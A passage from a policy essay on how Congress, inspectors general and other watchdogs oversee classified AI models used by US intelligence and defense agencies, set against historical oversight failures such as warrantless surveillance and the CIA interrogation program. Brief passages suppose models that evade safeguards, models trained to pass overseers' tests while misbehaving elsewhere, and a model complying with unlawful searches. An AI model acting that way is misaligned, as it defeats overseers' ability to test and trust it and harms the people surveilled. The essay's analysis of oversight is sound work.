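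Another question was when a company would tell the appropriate congressional committees about unlawful or unethical use of its products, and whether any contract term prevented it. The intelligence statutes require the President and the agencies to inform the committees. If an agency breaks the law with a model and doesn't notice, or doesn't want to admit it, the developer's engineers may be the only people outside the agency who know. A contract term that stopped the company from telling Congress could then keep the committees from finding out.

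Warner was vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee at the time, and two of the other signers, Kirsten Gillibrand and Mark Kelly, were also members. The rest sat on the armed services or appropriations committees. People in these posts should be among the best-informed members of Congress, yet they were asking companies which models the military had. Their questions are at least some evidence that the ordinary notices had not told them enough, though they may already have known the answers and wanted them made public, or wanted to compare the companies' account with the Pentagon's.

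A letter from six minority-party senators has no legal force, so the companies could ignore it. Even a full reply might never become public, because the senators invited the companies to send classified details by courier.

### The Senate intelligence bill

Some of the same senators were also working on legislation. On May 20, 2026, the Senate Intelligence Committee voted 14 to 3 for S. 4615, its *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), which includes a title on AI. According to his office's *Kelly Secures AI Oversight Provisions in Annual Intelligence Bill*, Senator Mark Kelly wrote several of the AI provisions so that Congress would "understand how it's being used" and could add safeguards before problems arise.

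Section 705 comes closest to a general duty to report on AI. Every 180 days, the Director of National Intelligence would send the intelligence committees a classified report on each "novel use" of AI that an agency was considering for the coming year. The report would cover the risks, the tests the agency had done, and the tests it still needed to do. A use counts as novel if it involves a capability missing from the agency's inventory of AI uses, breaks a restriction in that inventory, or meets the executive's definition of "high-impact." The requirement would expire in October 2032.

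This would be an improvement, because the committees would hear about new uses before those uses begin and learn what nobody had tested. But an agency could switch to a model that refuses far fewer requests, use it for the same tasks, and reasonably conclude that nothing in its inventory had changed.

Congress could fix this by adding to the definition any version whose developer changed which requests the model refuses. The rule would need a threshold, because developers update their models too often for the committees to read a notice about every update. The threshold might be a change of more than two percentage points in the refusal rate on a fixed set of test requests. The notice would also have to list the kinds of request affected, since the refusal rate alone doesn't show them.

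Under section 702, the Director would review how intelligence agencies use AI to support lethal targeting, and report to the committees within 180 days after the bill became law. The report would list the AI tools, their tasks, how much autonomy they have, and whether a person must check their output. It would also cover whether agencies tell users about a tool's limits, including which tasks the model "has been trained for or approved for use." That might show whether analysts know they are using a special version. The report would be unclassified but could include a classified annex. The bill requires only one report, so the information would gradually go out of date.

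Section 706 would require a label on AI output that agencies use in intelligence for lethal targeting. The label would identify the system or model, what it did, and an official who can answer questions about it. It would stay attached as the material moved between agencies, which would help an officer trace where a target list came from. However, the section requires the model's name but not its version, so output from before and after a retraining could carry the same label.

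Section 703 deals mainly with agentic AI. It has the Director consider requiring logs of these systems' actions and documents such as model cards, which describe a model and its test results. An agency using another agency's information might also have to tell the other agency about changes to the AI system that could make the information less useful or less secure. This is fairly close to a duty to report a changed model, but the notice would go to the other agency, not to Congress.

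Only section 711 is triggered by a model's own behavior. It would bar intelligence agencies from using a model if a federal court has found that it generated child sexual abuse material or nonconsensual intimate images, or if an agency head confirms that it fails a federal standard on such content. Agencies would have 180 days to remove the model, unless they added adequate safeguards or the developer fixed the problem. An agency head could waive the ban for national security or research reasons, but would have to notify the committees within seven days and explain why. Congress could apply the same design to other behavior, for example by requiring a waiver and a seven-day notice for any model that helps with warrantless searches of Americans' messages when testers ask it to.

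The committee's members disagreed about whether the bill as a whole strengthens oversight. In a joint announcement, Warner called it "meaningful oversight of the nation's intelligence agencies" (Senate Intelligence Committee, 2026). Ron Wyden, one of the three senators who voted no, called it "a dramatic retreat" from years of congressional oversight.

One of Wyden's objections is that the bill would end Senate confirmation for the general counsels of the CIA and the Director of National Intelligence's office. He doesn't mention AI, but the objection applies directly to it, because these lawyers help decide what "lawful use" of a model means in secret and which of their legal interpretations the committees hear about. Confirmation hearings are one of the few occasions when senators can question them publicly about their views.

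Wyden also filed two amendments to the classified annex, about intelligence activities that troubled him. Chairman Tom Cotton ruled that they had missed the committee's deadline, and the Republican majority upheld the ruling 9 to 8. Wyden wrote that he had submitted them five days before the meeting, and that he couldn't recall the committee ever refusing to consider an amendment to the annex in his more than 25 years as a member. He and Martin Heinrich voted against the bill partly because of this refusal and partly because of the activities.

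Neither senator revealed what the activities were, so there is no reason to assume they involved AI. But the episode shows that a member can know about a secret program, object to it, and still not get a debate, even in a closed session where everyone is cleared to hear it.

The five Republicans' additional views were mostly about domestic spying. They accused intelligence agencies of drifting into domestic matters under Biden, and welcomed a provision that limits the legal definition of "intelligence" to foreign intelligence and counterintelligence. The narrower definition would make it harder for an agency to justify a model that sorts Americans by their politics. But it could also lead an agency that built such a model anyway to call the work law enforcement and argue that the intelligence committees had no right to hear about it.

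### The House bill and a bill on contractors

The House Intelligence Committee passed its own version on July 20, 2026. The committee says the bill significantly increases funding for frontier models in intelligence and cyber missions, and gives the intelligence agencies a chief AI officer to coordinate their work. The bill also prohibits agencies from concealing financial information from the committees, another sign that members don't think the general duty to inform them is enough.

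More money for frontier models will probably mean more tailored versions. A single AI officer would at least give the committees one person to ask about all of them, though that person would also be responsible for expanding their use.

A third bill, proposed by Gillibrand and Jim Banks, a Republican, would apply to companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). They would have to tell the Pentagon about their security practices, who has access to their models' weights and training, and any past cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted without prompting. At least every 90 days, they would have to certify that this information was still accurate and complete.

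The companies would also have to report a national security incident, such as the theft of a model's weights, within 72 hours. They would have to report a material vulnerability in a model, or worrying behavior by it, within seven days of discovering that the problem was material. Both deadlines are shorter than the intelligence agencies' 14 days, which start only when an agency head decides that something is reportable.

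If the bill's $100 million threshold refers to a deal's maximum value, the bill would cover all four companies that won $200 million awards in 2025. If it refers to money the government has committed, the bill might exclude some of them.

The bill was written mainly to address theft, sabotage and models that misbehave. Its reports would help if a developer altered a model without the Pentagon's knowledge. They would help less if the Pentagon had asked for a model that rarely refuses, because the company would only be telling the Pentagon about its own order. The reports would still be useful to Congress, since the defense committees could ask the Pentagon for documents that they now have no reason to think exist.

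### What changes in January 2027

The Senate intelligence bill was placed on the calendar in May 2026, and the committee filed its report in August. The House version had cleared its committee by then, and Banks and Gillibrand's bill was newly proposed in October. Congress often passes intelligence bills as part of the annual defense act, as it did for fiscal years 2023 and 2025, and usually finishes that act in December. The 2027 defense bill was therefore the most likely way for the AI provisions to become law before the current Congress ends on January 3. Bills that haven't passed by then expire, and their sponsors have to reintroduce them.

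Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections and take control in January. Their members will chair the intelligence, armed services and appropriations committees, choose the subjects of hearings, and have the votes to follow a letter like the one from March with a subpoena. Cotton's ruling on the annex survived by one vote on party lines, and the committee rejected two other Wyden amendments by the same party-line margin, so similar disputes could now go the other way.

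President Trump can still veto any new law, and overriding him takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. The Gang of Eight will still have four members from each party, because the law gives both parties the same number of seats whichever one controls Congress. If an agency shares a model's details only with those eight, the election changes very little.

However, the new majorities can learn about the models without a new law. Either intelligence committee can already request the information that section 705 would have agencies send, including the test results for every tailored model the agencies use, and the agencies must by law provide what they have.

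## How oversight performed in earlier classified programs

A 1980 law requires officials to keep Congress's intelligence committees "fully and currently informed," so there are more than four decades of evidence about how they carry out that duty. Anyone who defends secret AI models by pointing to other secret programs is relying on that record. For each program, it matters whom officials told, how much they told them, and what those people could do about it. It also matters how the public found out, because if a newspaper reveals something a committee already knew, the committee has to explain why it hadn't acted.

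### The Church Committee

Before 1976, neither chamber of Congress had a permanent intelligence committee. The CIA answered to a few senior members of the armed services and appropriations committees, who met its directors privately and had hardly any staff to check what they heard. Some preferred this arrangement, including Senator Leverett Saltonstall, who told the Senate in 1956 that the CIA was willing to talk but that he was reluctant to seek information he would rather not have.

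This arrangement collapsed after the New York Times reported in December 1974 that the CIA had spied on Americans who opposed the Vietnam War. The Senate set up a temporary committee under Frank Church, an Idaho Democrat. The committee investigated for 15 months and issued its report on April 29, 1976, according to the U.S. Senate Historical Office's *Senate Select Committee to Study Governmental Operations with Respect to Intelligence Activities*.

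The Church Committee found that the CIA had given Americans LSD to study brainwashing and interrogation, and had opened mail sent to the Soviet Union and China. The Levin Center's *Frank Church and the Church Committee* (2021) also describes Project SHAMROCK, in which telegraph companies gave the National Security Agency (NSA) copies of all telegrams entering or leaving the country. SHAMROCK ran for about 30 years and, like classified AI models, depended on private companies. Few people in Congress knew enough to ask the companies about it.

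The Church Committee had a large staff, subpoena power and members from both parties, but it uncovered most of these programs years or decades too late. The Senate and House then created permanent committees so that someone in Congress would hear about such programs while they were still running.

### Warrantless surveillance after 2001

In October 2001 President Bush authorized the NSA to intercept some international calls and emails of people in the United States without the court orders that surveillance law normally required. The White House told only a few congressional leaders. Jay Rockefeller became the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee in January 2003, but his staff said he first heard about the program on July 17 of that year, according to UPI (2005).

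That day Rockefeller wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney by hand. He said that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer, and that because he couldn't consult staff or counsel, he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities" (quoted in Media Matters, 2006). He kept a copy in a sealed envelope in the committee's secure rooms. The journalist James Risen, quoted in a timeline by the digital rights group EFF, found no evidence that Cheney replied.

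Rockefeller released the letter in December 2005, after the New York Times revealed the program. According to The Washington Times (2005), the committee's Republican chairman, Pat Roberts, replied that a senator has "significant tools" for influencing the executive branch and that "feigning helplessness" isn't one of them. Rockefeller could indeed have demanded more briefings or threatened to hold up other business. But the committee's strongest powers require votes, and he couldn't tell most of his colleagues what they would be voting on.

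The Senate acted quickly against a similar program that it was free to discuss. Rockefeller wrote that the briefing had reminded him of Total Information Awareness, a publicly known Pentagon research project to search huge collections of personal data for signs of terrorism. On July 18, 2003, the day after his letter, the Senate voted unanimously to block the project's funding, according to a timeline by the blog emptywheel (2007). Although Congress later made exceptions for some military and foreign surveillance, the project still met more opposition than the NSA program did.

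The most effective resistance came from inside the executive branch. In March 2004, Justice Department officials who thought part of the program was illegal prepared to resign, and Bush changed it. After the program became public, the administration defended it by saying that Congress had vetted it in briefings. One of those briefings had left Rockefeller unable to judge the program, and Shrader reported for the Associated Press that some Democrats who had attended briefings said they had never approved it.

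In 2008 Congress ordered a review that produced the Offices of Inspectors General's *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009). The inspectors general concluded that the program had received too little legal review at the start and that its effectiveness was unclear, according to a New York Times summary in *IGs' Report on President Bush's Warrantless Surveillance Program* (Nancy Pelosi's office, 2009). They interviewed more than 200 people, but several of the most important witnesses refused, including former attorney general John Ashcroft and former CIA director George Tenet, according to Democracy Now!'s *Gov't Report* (2009).

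The committees received the full classified report in 2009. The public got a partly declassified version in 2015, and only because the New York Times had sued for it, according to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General (2019).

### Phone records under Section 215

The NSA also collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, including the numbers, times and lengths of calls, but not what people said. From 2006 the government justified this under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let it obtain records "relevant" to an authorized investigation. Its lawyers argued that everyone's records were relevant because some might later prove useful, and a secret surveillance court repeatedly agreed.

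This time the intelligence committees knew, and most of their members accepted the program. Two members who didn't, Ron Wyden and Mark Udall, warned in 2011 that Americans would be stunned and angry to learn how the government interpreted the law, but secrecy rules kept them from explaining why. Other members of Congress could in principle read a classified description before voting to renew the law, but in 2011 the House committee didn't pass on the invitation to the rest of the House.

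The public learned of the program in June 2013, when The Guardian published a secret court order that Edward Snowden had leaked. In May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York ruled that Section 215 had never authorized the program, which had by then existed for a decade or more, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Wake-Up Call* (2015). Justia's *ACLU v. Clapper* (2015) explains that the judges didn't decide whether the program also violated the Constitution, and that they left a lower court to reconsider whether to stop it.

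The government had argued that Congress approved the bulk collection program by renewing Section 215. In *ACLU et al v Clapper*, Judge Lynch, writing for the court, rejected this argument because many members of Congress and the whole public had not known about the program. After the leak, that reasoning would no longer apply to a new renewal. The Congressional Research Service's *The Potential Impact of the Second Circuit's Ruling Against Bulk Collection* noted that courts might treat renewing Section 215 unchanged as approval. Congress instead ended bulk collection in June 2015.

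This case is the hardest for those who argue that oversight makes secrecy legitimate, because the committees' failure can't be explained by ignorance. They had cleared staff, years to think, and the power to propose a change in the law. They knew about the program and let it continue under a legal theory that an appeals court rejected after hearing the other side. A committee can check whether officials follow the rules Congress set, but if it accepts a secret new meaning for those rules, it is making a decision that belongs to Congress as a whole.

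### The CIA interrogation program

In a program that began in 2002, the CIA held at least 119 people in secret prisons and brutally interrogated some of them. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Committee Study of the Central Intelligence Agency's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014) describes what the agency told Congress. The Justice Department approved ten interrogation techniques on August 1, 2002. The CIA briefed the committee's leaders in September, after interrogators had begun using the techniques. When the chairman, Bob Graham, asked for more information, the agency didn't respond, and its staff noted internally that he would soon be leaving the committee.

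The other members learned about the techniques on September 6, 2006, the day Bush publicly acknowledged the program. By then 117 of the 119 prisoners had entered CIA custody. Feinstein (2014), in *Senate Select Committee on Intelligence Study of the CIA's Detention and Interrogation*, recalled that CIA Director Michael Hayden mentioned a "tummy slap" at that briefing and presented all the techniques as minimally harmful. According to the agency's own records, interrogators kept prisoners awake for up to 180 hours and waterboarded one man in "a series of near drownings."

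Once more members knew about the CIA's coercive interrogations, Congress tried to stop them. In February 2008 it passed a bill that would have limited the CIA to the techniques in the Army's interrogation manual, but President George W. Bush vetoed it.

The full investigation began with a New York Times report in December 2007 that the CIA had destroyed videotapes of two prisoners' interrogations. Hayden told the committee that destroying the tapes had been acceptable partly because Congress had never requested them, although the committee hadn't known that they existed. According to Feinstein, CIA emails show that the agency destroyed the tapes shortly after its lawyers worried that Congress might find out about them.

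In March 2009 the committee voted 14 to 1 to investigate. Its staff spent more than three years reviewing over six million pages. They used the CIA's own records to check 20 prominent cases in which the agency said the techniques had stopped a plot or led to a capture, and found all 20 claims wrong in some fundamental way.

Fortune (2014) reported that intelligence officials and Republicans strongly disputed this, saying the program had produced much of the information used against al Qaeda's leaders. The investigators had interviewed no CIA officers, because a criminal investigation was under way and the agency would not instruct its staff to take part. Republicans on the Senate Intelligence Committee also challenged the finding that the CIA had impeded Congress, including the study's account of when the briefings took place. But even if the delay in 2002 had an innocent explanation, most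 members were told nothing for another four years.

The CIA had insisted that the Senate's investigators work in a building it leased, on a computer network it ran. In January 2014, CIA staff suspected that the investigators had obtained internal documents they weren't supposed to have, and searched the investigators' files. The CIA Office of Inspector General's *Summary of Report* (2014) found that five employees had improperly accessed the Senate staff's drive or caused others to. The CIA had also reported the Senate staff to the Justice Department for possible crimes, based on inaccurate information. Director John Brennan apologized to the committee's leaders, PBS reported.

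A review board that Brennan appointed was more forgiving. The CIA's *Final Report of the Rendition, Detention, and Interrogation Network Agency Accountability Board* (2014) pointed out that the two sides had never signed an agreement about access, and that Senate staff had clicked past a warning that the CIA might monitor them. The board found that CIA staff had improperly read only five emails, none of them substantive. Even on this account, the CIA could inspect the files of the Senate staff investigating it whenever it saw a security reason to.

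### Two secret aircraft

The F-117 was the first operational aircraft built to be very hard to see on radar. Lockheed won the development contract in November 1978, flew the first one 31 months later and eventually built 59. The Pentagon didn't admit the aircraft existed until November 1988. *Lockheed F-117 Nighthawk* (Campbell, 2022) reports that F-117s struck important targets in the 1991 Gulf War without a loss.

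Lockheed's stealth aircraft succeeded with little congressional oversight, since few people in Congress knew much about it. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Skunk Works Fielded Stealth* (1992) credits the project's success partly to "relative immunity from congressional and press scrutiny." Only six officers monitored the work for the Air Force, an arrangement Lockheed's program manager called "delightful."

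The F-117's reputation as a model program also suffered a little once outsiders saw its cost and schedule figures. The Air Force later told a Senate subcommittee that development costs had grown by 53 percent and that the schedule had slipped by almost a year. The case supports the idea that a good team can do well in secret, but it offers little evidence of whether overseers would have caught a failing program.

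Oversight performed poorly in the case of the Navy's A-12, a stealth attack aircraft for carriers. The A-12 was a special access program from the start, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Review of the A-12 Aircraft Program* (1991). The 1988 development contract had a ceiling of $4.777 billion, with a first flight due in June 1990.

Congress had worried for some time that the Pentagon was using special access to avoid oversight or hide mismanagement, according to *Special Access Programs and the Defense Budget* (Maroni, 1989). Congress had therefore required regular cost reports on three secret programs, including the A-12.

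The Pentagon had an office that specialized in spotting cost overruns early, but secrecy denied it access to the A-12 program until March 26, 1990. Abba (2026) recounts in *The A-12 Cost Overrun* that an analyst who got access that day immediately reported that the contract was a disaster. The office's head, Gary Christle, checked the figures and concluded that costs would exceed the ceiling by at least $1 billion. Abba worked for Christle and admired him, but the official inquiries support the main facts.

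The Pentagon's top acquisition official, John Betti, heard the estimate on April 4 but didn't press it, because he regarded Christle as "a new kid on the block" on the A-12. Secrecy had kept the best analysts out of the program for years, which made it easier to dismiss them as newcomers. According to GAO, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney told Congress on April 26 that the aircraft would fly by early 1991 and development would stay within the ceiling. On May 31 the Navy committed another $1.198 billion for six more aircraft. The next day the contractors admitted that they would miss the schedule and exceed the ceiling by more than they could absorb.

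Cheney decided to end the A-12 program in January 1991, when the Pentagon had spent about $3 billion on it, according to GAO. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the A-12 Went Down* (1991) lists excessive secrecy as one of four causes, because it kept officials away and led people to pass on information orally instead of in writing. But a Navy inquiry found that the ordinary controls could have revealed the overrun if managers had used them properly. According to Abba, one admiral suppressed bad news about costs to help win approval for the next stage.

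### How the cases score

The table gives rough judgments of the people in Congress who were supposed to oversee each program while it was running. "Partly" for independence means that members of both parties took part, but some had political or local reasons to protect the program.

| Program | Informed | Independent | Competent | Able to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic spying before 1975 | No | Partly | No, with hardly any staff | On paper, through the budget |
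| Warrantless surveillance, 2001–05 | Partly, and only a few leaders | Partly | No, without staff or lawyers | Barely |
| Phone records, 2006–13 | Yes for the committees, no for many other members | Partly | Mostly | Partly, but unable to explain objections publicly |
| CIA interrogation, 2002–06 | No, late and inaccurately | Partly | No | Barely |
| F-117, 1978–88 | Only a few members | Unclear | Unclear | Yes, through the budget |
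| A-12, 1984–90 | No, on cost and schedule | Partly | Unclear, with the best analysts shut out | Yes, but on false information |

None of the programs meets all four conditions. The most common failure is that overseers didn't know enough. Limiting briefings to a few leaders usually also weakened the overseers' competence and ability to act. The Church Committee and the later Senate investigation of the CIA would score much better, but both came after most of the harm was done.

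### Successes that nobody hears about

This sample may make oversight look less effective than it was, because newspapers investigate scandals and seldom report problems that a committee raised and the agency fixed. Maroni mentions about 200 Pentagon special access approvals in the late 1980s. If oversight worked for 180 of them and failed for 20, and the public heard about 5 of the successes and 10 of the failures, two thirds of the known cases would be failures, even though the true failure rate was 10 percent.

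The sample could also understate how often oversight failed. Most of these failures came out because an insider talked to a reporter, so a program whose staff all stayed quiet wouldn't appear in it. Some programs may look like successes only because nobody has examined them. Maroni reports that the congressional staff who reviewed the Pentagon's secret programs generally considered their own review procedures as rigorous as those for intelligence programs, but they were judging their own work.

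These cases can't show how often secret oversight fails, but they do allow comparisons of the same program before and after more people gained access to it. The A-12 overrun came to light within about a day of cost specialists seeing the data. Congress voted to restrict CIA interrogations after the full intelligence committees learned of them, and it ended bulk collection of phone records after the program became public. Wider knowledge doesn't always lead to a ban. After the warrantless surveillance became public, Congress gave much of it a legal basis in 2008, though people could read that law and vote against its supporters.

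### Where the comparison with AI models holds

Secret interpretations of the law could matter as much for AI models as they did for phone records. Laperruque (2026), in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense*, notes that the contract relies on legal authorities that the government has used to justify bulk surveillance. The government has long held that "surveillance" means collecting data, not searching data it already has. If officials read the contract that way, they might use a model to search Americans' records without breaching a ban on domestic surveillance. A committee could learn of this interpretation and accept it, as the committees accepted the government's reading of "relevant."

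The CIA's interrogation program also relied on contractors, who by 2008 made up 85 percent of the unit that ran it. Two psychologists under contract designed the interrogation techniques, carried out some of the interrogations, and helped judge whether the techniques worked. AI developers would be in a similar position if they tailored a model for an agency, tested it, and then told the agency that it worked well.

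The committee's trouble with the CIA's computers could also recur. If the committee's engineers tested a classified model on the agency's network, the agency could read their test requests and have the developer train the model to do well on them, while the model still behaved badly on others. The committee would need its own computers, or at least a signed agreement about who may see its work.

### Where the comparison breaks down

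An agency can replace a model overnight, whereas an aircraft takes years to change and inspectors can walk around it. If a committee tests a model in March and the developer retrains it in April, the test results describe a model no longer in use. The agency might also delete the old version, as the CIA destroyed its tapes, and no one could find out how it would have answered an unlawful request. Congress could require agencies to keep every retired version and a record of when each was in use. Storing them would cost very little compared with training them.

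Most of the earlier programs also had one main function. A senator who understood how the phone-records program worked could form an opinion of the whole program. A single AI model may translate letters, write code and rank targets, so overseers who approve one use learn little about the others. The Senate's investigators could also review the case of each of the CIA's 119 known prisoners, but a widely used model may answer millions of requests, too many to review individually. If one request in 100,000 is abusive, a random sample of 10,000 has only about a 10 percent chance of including one.

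On the other hand, a computer can search every logged request for suspicious ones, so a committee with good logs might do in days what took its staff years with the CIA's files. The search would still miss abuses it wasn't designed to find, and officials who knew its criteria could word their requests to avoid detection.

The most helpful difference is that developers sell closely related models to the public. Lockheed sold no civilian version of the F-117 that outside engineers could study. Thousands of researchers without clearances study the public versions of Claude, ChatGPT and other models, and many of the weaknesses they find probably exist in the classified versions too. A committee can hire these researchers to help design its tests without telling them anything secret.

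A developer with millions of ordinary customers has a reputation to protect, so it has more reason than most weapons makers to argue with the Pentagon in public. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon revealed more about the terms for classified AI than any official announcement had. But familiarity with a developer's public products can also mislead people. Those who approved money for the F-117 did not think they already knew how it flew, but a senator who uses ChatGPT every day may assume that the military's version behaves the same way.

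To compare the government version with the public one, a committee also has to know which public version the developer started from and keep a copy of it, because companies regularly withdraw older models.

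## Inspectors general, auditors and other independent watchdogs

Few members of Congress will compare two versions of a model themselves, so they depend on permanent watchdogs for detailed checking, chiefly the inspectors general. An inspector general works inside an agency, audits and investigates it, and reports to both its head and Congress. Inspectors general produced the 2009 review of warrantless surveillance and one of the inquiries into the A-12. Both reports came too late to prevent the problems they described, but their investigators saw records that most members of Congress had not.

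### How inspectors general work

The President nominates the inspectors general of the main departments and the CIA, and the Senate confirms them. By law, the President should choose them for integrity and ability, without regard to party. At some agencies, such as the Defense Intelligence Agency, the director appoints the inspector general.

The Inspector General of the Intelligence Community, who covers programs under the Director of National Intelligence, is the most important of these officials for models used in intelligence work. The U.S. Code's *Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* gives this official direct access to the records, employees and contractors needed for an inquiry, and an agency can't refuse merely because the material is highly classified. The inspector general can also subpoena documents from companies, and so could demand the examples a developer used to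 retrain an agency's model even if the agency never received them.

The inspector general reports to the Director at least twice a year, and the Director passes the report to the intelligence committees. If a problem is particularly serious, the inspector general must report it to the Director immediately, and the Director has seven days to send that report to the committees.

The U.S. Code (2021) also lets the Director stop an inquiry if the Director decides this is necessary to protect "vital national security interests", but the committees must receive the reasons within seven days. The Code sets the same deadline when the CIA's director limits an inquiry at that agency. At the Pentagon, the Secretary of Defense can block inquiries into intelligence matters and sensitive operational plans, and Congress may wait up to 60 days for the reasons.

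Delaying an inquiry is safer for a director than openly stopping it, because only stopping it triggers a notice that shows the committees where to look. Christopher Fox, the intelligence community's inspector general since October 2025, told the House Intelligence Committee in *Statement for the Record* (2026) that his office routinely meets "delay, deter, deny" tactics, and that agencies control access to their own systems, staff and records. He wrote that the law on access is "merely ornamental" without enforcement.

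### An engineer's complaint

Suppose an AI company's engineer with a security clearance maintains an intelligence agency's tailored model at the agency. She finds in the logs that officials have used it to identify Americans who wrote to a foreign journalist, and to summarize their messages without the court orders the law requires. The model complied every time. She can't tell her boss at the company, who has no clearance.

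She can lawfully take the matter to the inspector general as an "urgent concern," a route open to contractors' employees as well as government staff. An urgent concern can be a serious or flagrant abuse or violation of law in an intelligence activity that involves classified information, but not a difference of opinion about policy. Her complaint could stall because the agency's lawyers may have approved the searches in a secret memo that she can't read without a need-to-know. The inspector general might then treat her complaint as a disagreement with the lawyers.

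She also has to pick the right office. If a military command ran the searches as part of an operation, the Pentagon's inspector general would probably be responsible. When an agency and a command share a model, each office may leave the case to the other or start its own inquiry without saying so. Fox described a similar case from January 2026, in which an agency's own inspector general told his investigator that it knew of no "responsive documents" on a matter it had already been reviewing for eight days.

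The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint appears credible, which is very little time for a case about a model. Investigators would need the logs, the exact version in use and somebody who could say whether the developer had trained it to comply. In the January case, which was about people and memos, Fox was still not confident on the fourteenth day that his team had the evidence for an informed decision. When he reviewed how his office had handled the 52 urgent concern complaints it received over five fiscal years, he found systemic delays.

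If the inspector general finds the complaint credible, it goes to the Director, who has seven days to forward it to the committees. In 2019 the acting Director held back a complaint about President Trump's phone call with Ukraine's president, because the Justice Department advised that it wasn't an urgent concern. The committees learned of its existence only because the inspector general, Michael Atkinson, wrote to them. Trump fired Atkinson the following April. Congress later gave the inspector general sole authority to decide what counts as an urgent concern. But the law sets no penalty for a Director who misses the deadline, and courts can't review what either official does with a complaint.

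If the inspector general doesn't find the complaint credible, the engineer may go to the committees herself. She must first notify the Director, through the inspector general, and get instructions on how to contact the committees securely. An official could easily block her by delaying those instructions. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee, Section 306 of the Senate intelligence bill would require inspectors general to give whistleblowers the instructions within seven days of learning that they intend to contact the committees.

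If nobody delays, the committees hear about the searches within three weeks. Until then the agency can keep using the model, and this procedure doesn't require it to preserve the version she complained about.

The law protects her, but weakly. Since 2018 it has barred intelligence contractors from punishing employees for lawful disclosures like hers, and agencies may not revoke a clearance in retaliation. To enforce these protections, she must generally go back to an inspector general. She can then ask for a review by a panel of three inspectors general, which can only recommend a remedy. Employees of other Pentagon contractors can sue over retaliation, but the law that allows this excludes disclosures about intelligence activities. The company could also move her to an unclassified project and say the customer had asked for someone else, which would be hard to disprove.

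An agency could report her to the Justice Department for mishandling secrets, much as the CIA reported the Senate's investigators. Section 608 of the Senate bill would require agencies to tell the committees when they make such a report about a current or former intelligence employee. The committee's summary doesn't mention contractors, so the rule might not cover her.

### The firings since January 2025

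On January 24, 2025, President Trump fired more than a dozen inspectors general in a two-sentence email that cited "changing priorities." Legis1, a site that tracks Congress, puts the number at about 17, out of 70 inspector general posts set up by statute. One of those fired was Robert Storch, the Pentagon's inspector general, whose office would have been the natural one to examine the AI contracts signed that July.

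The law requires the President to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before removing an inspector general. Trump gave neither, and eight of the inspectors general he fired sued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*, Judge Ana Reyes concluded in September 2025 that he had almost undoubtedly broken the law. But she refused to reinstate them, reasoning that he could give proper notice and lawfully fire them again a month later. Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025) quotes her as writing that losing 30 days in the job was not an irreparable injury.

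Her reasoning follows from how little the law protects these officials. The law makes a President wait and explain before firing them, but doesn't limit the reasons. If the fired officials eventually win, they might get some back pay and a declaration that the firings were unlawful, which is unlikely to deter a President who wants to end an inquiry.

Reyes then paused the case until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, which concerned the firing of a member of the Federal Trade Commission. On June 29, 2026, the Court ruled 6 to 3 that Congress can't stop the President from removing the commission's members at will. The decision did not cover inspectors general, and requiring the President to give notice restricts him less than banning firings without cause. In July Reyes told the parties to prepare for summary judgment, in which a judge decides a case without a trial, so the lawsuit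 was still pending a year and a half after the firings.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a small agency that reviews counterterrorism programs for their effects on privacy, fared worse. In 2014 it reported that the bulk collection of phone records lacked a sound legal basis, more than a year before the appeals court said so. The board has five seats and needs three members to conduct oversight business. Four were serving in January 2025, when Trump removed its Democrats and left one Republican, Beth Williams, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025).

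One of the removed members was Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist who could have judged technical evidence about a model. He and another member, Travis LeBlanc, sued and won in May 2025. The judge wrote that unlimited removal of members would leave the board "beholden to the very authority it is supposed to oversee" (quoted in The Record, *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*). The D.C. Circuit appeals court suspended that ruling on July 1 (*LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, 2025) and later put the appeal on hold to wait for *Slaughter*. The case was still undecided in mid-November 2026, when James (*Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, 2026) urged the court to side with the board.

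The two men can still argue that the privacy board differs from the trade commission. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the Court relied on the commission's powers to make binding rules, decide cases and sue in the government's name. The privacy board has none of these powers and only reads files and gives advice. But the Court also wrote very broadly about the President's control of executive officers and declined to define where executive power ends, so the two men could easily lose.

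New appointments can weaken independence too. Before becoming inspector general, Fox was a senior adviser to the Director of National Intelligence, according to ODNI's *Inspector General*. In *Statement on National Security Agency Whistleblower Matter*, Greenblatt objected to this. He also objected that Director Tulsi Gabbard placed another of her top advisers in the inspector general's office in May 2025, two weeks after a whistleblower reportedly first contacted the office's hotline. Greenblatt was the Interior Department's inspector general until the January firings, so he has a personal grievance, but the sequence would worry people considering a complaint.

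None of this proves that Fox protects the Director. His statement to the House committee is unusually blunt about the intelligence agencies. But in his most detailed example of obstruction, the people wronged worked for the Director's own office. An inquiry that embarrassed the Director would be a better test of Fox's independence.

### The case for law enforcement powers

Fox wants Congress to give his office criminal investigators who can preserve evidence and compel testimony. He says 25 other inspectors general already have law enforcement authority. Senator Grassley's office, which is promoting the change, says they include those at the Railroad Retirement Board and the Tennessee Valley Authority.

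Fox's best evidence is the case of a contractor who searched the security files of 159 people without permission in June 2021. Fox's office had to wait 16 months for coordination with the FBI before it could interview the contractor, who stayed in the intelligence community for another 15 months. In another case, investigators waited 19 months for the Justice Department to decide against prosecuting an employee who had bought illegal gun parts from a Chinese company.

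Delays like these would ruin an investigation of a model, because the version in question might no longer exist after 19 months. Investigators who could quickly get a warrant for the logs and a copy of the weights would have a much better chance. Fox also asked for explicit power to inspect every system, with no exception for "novel technologies."

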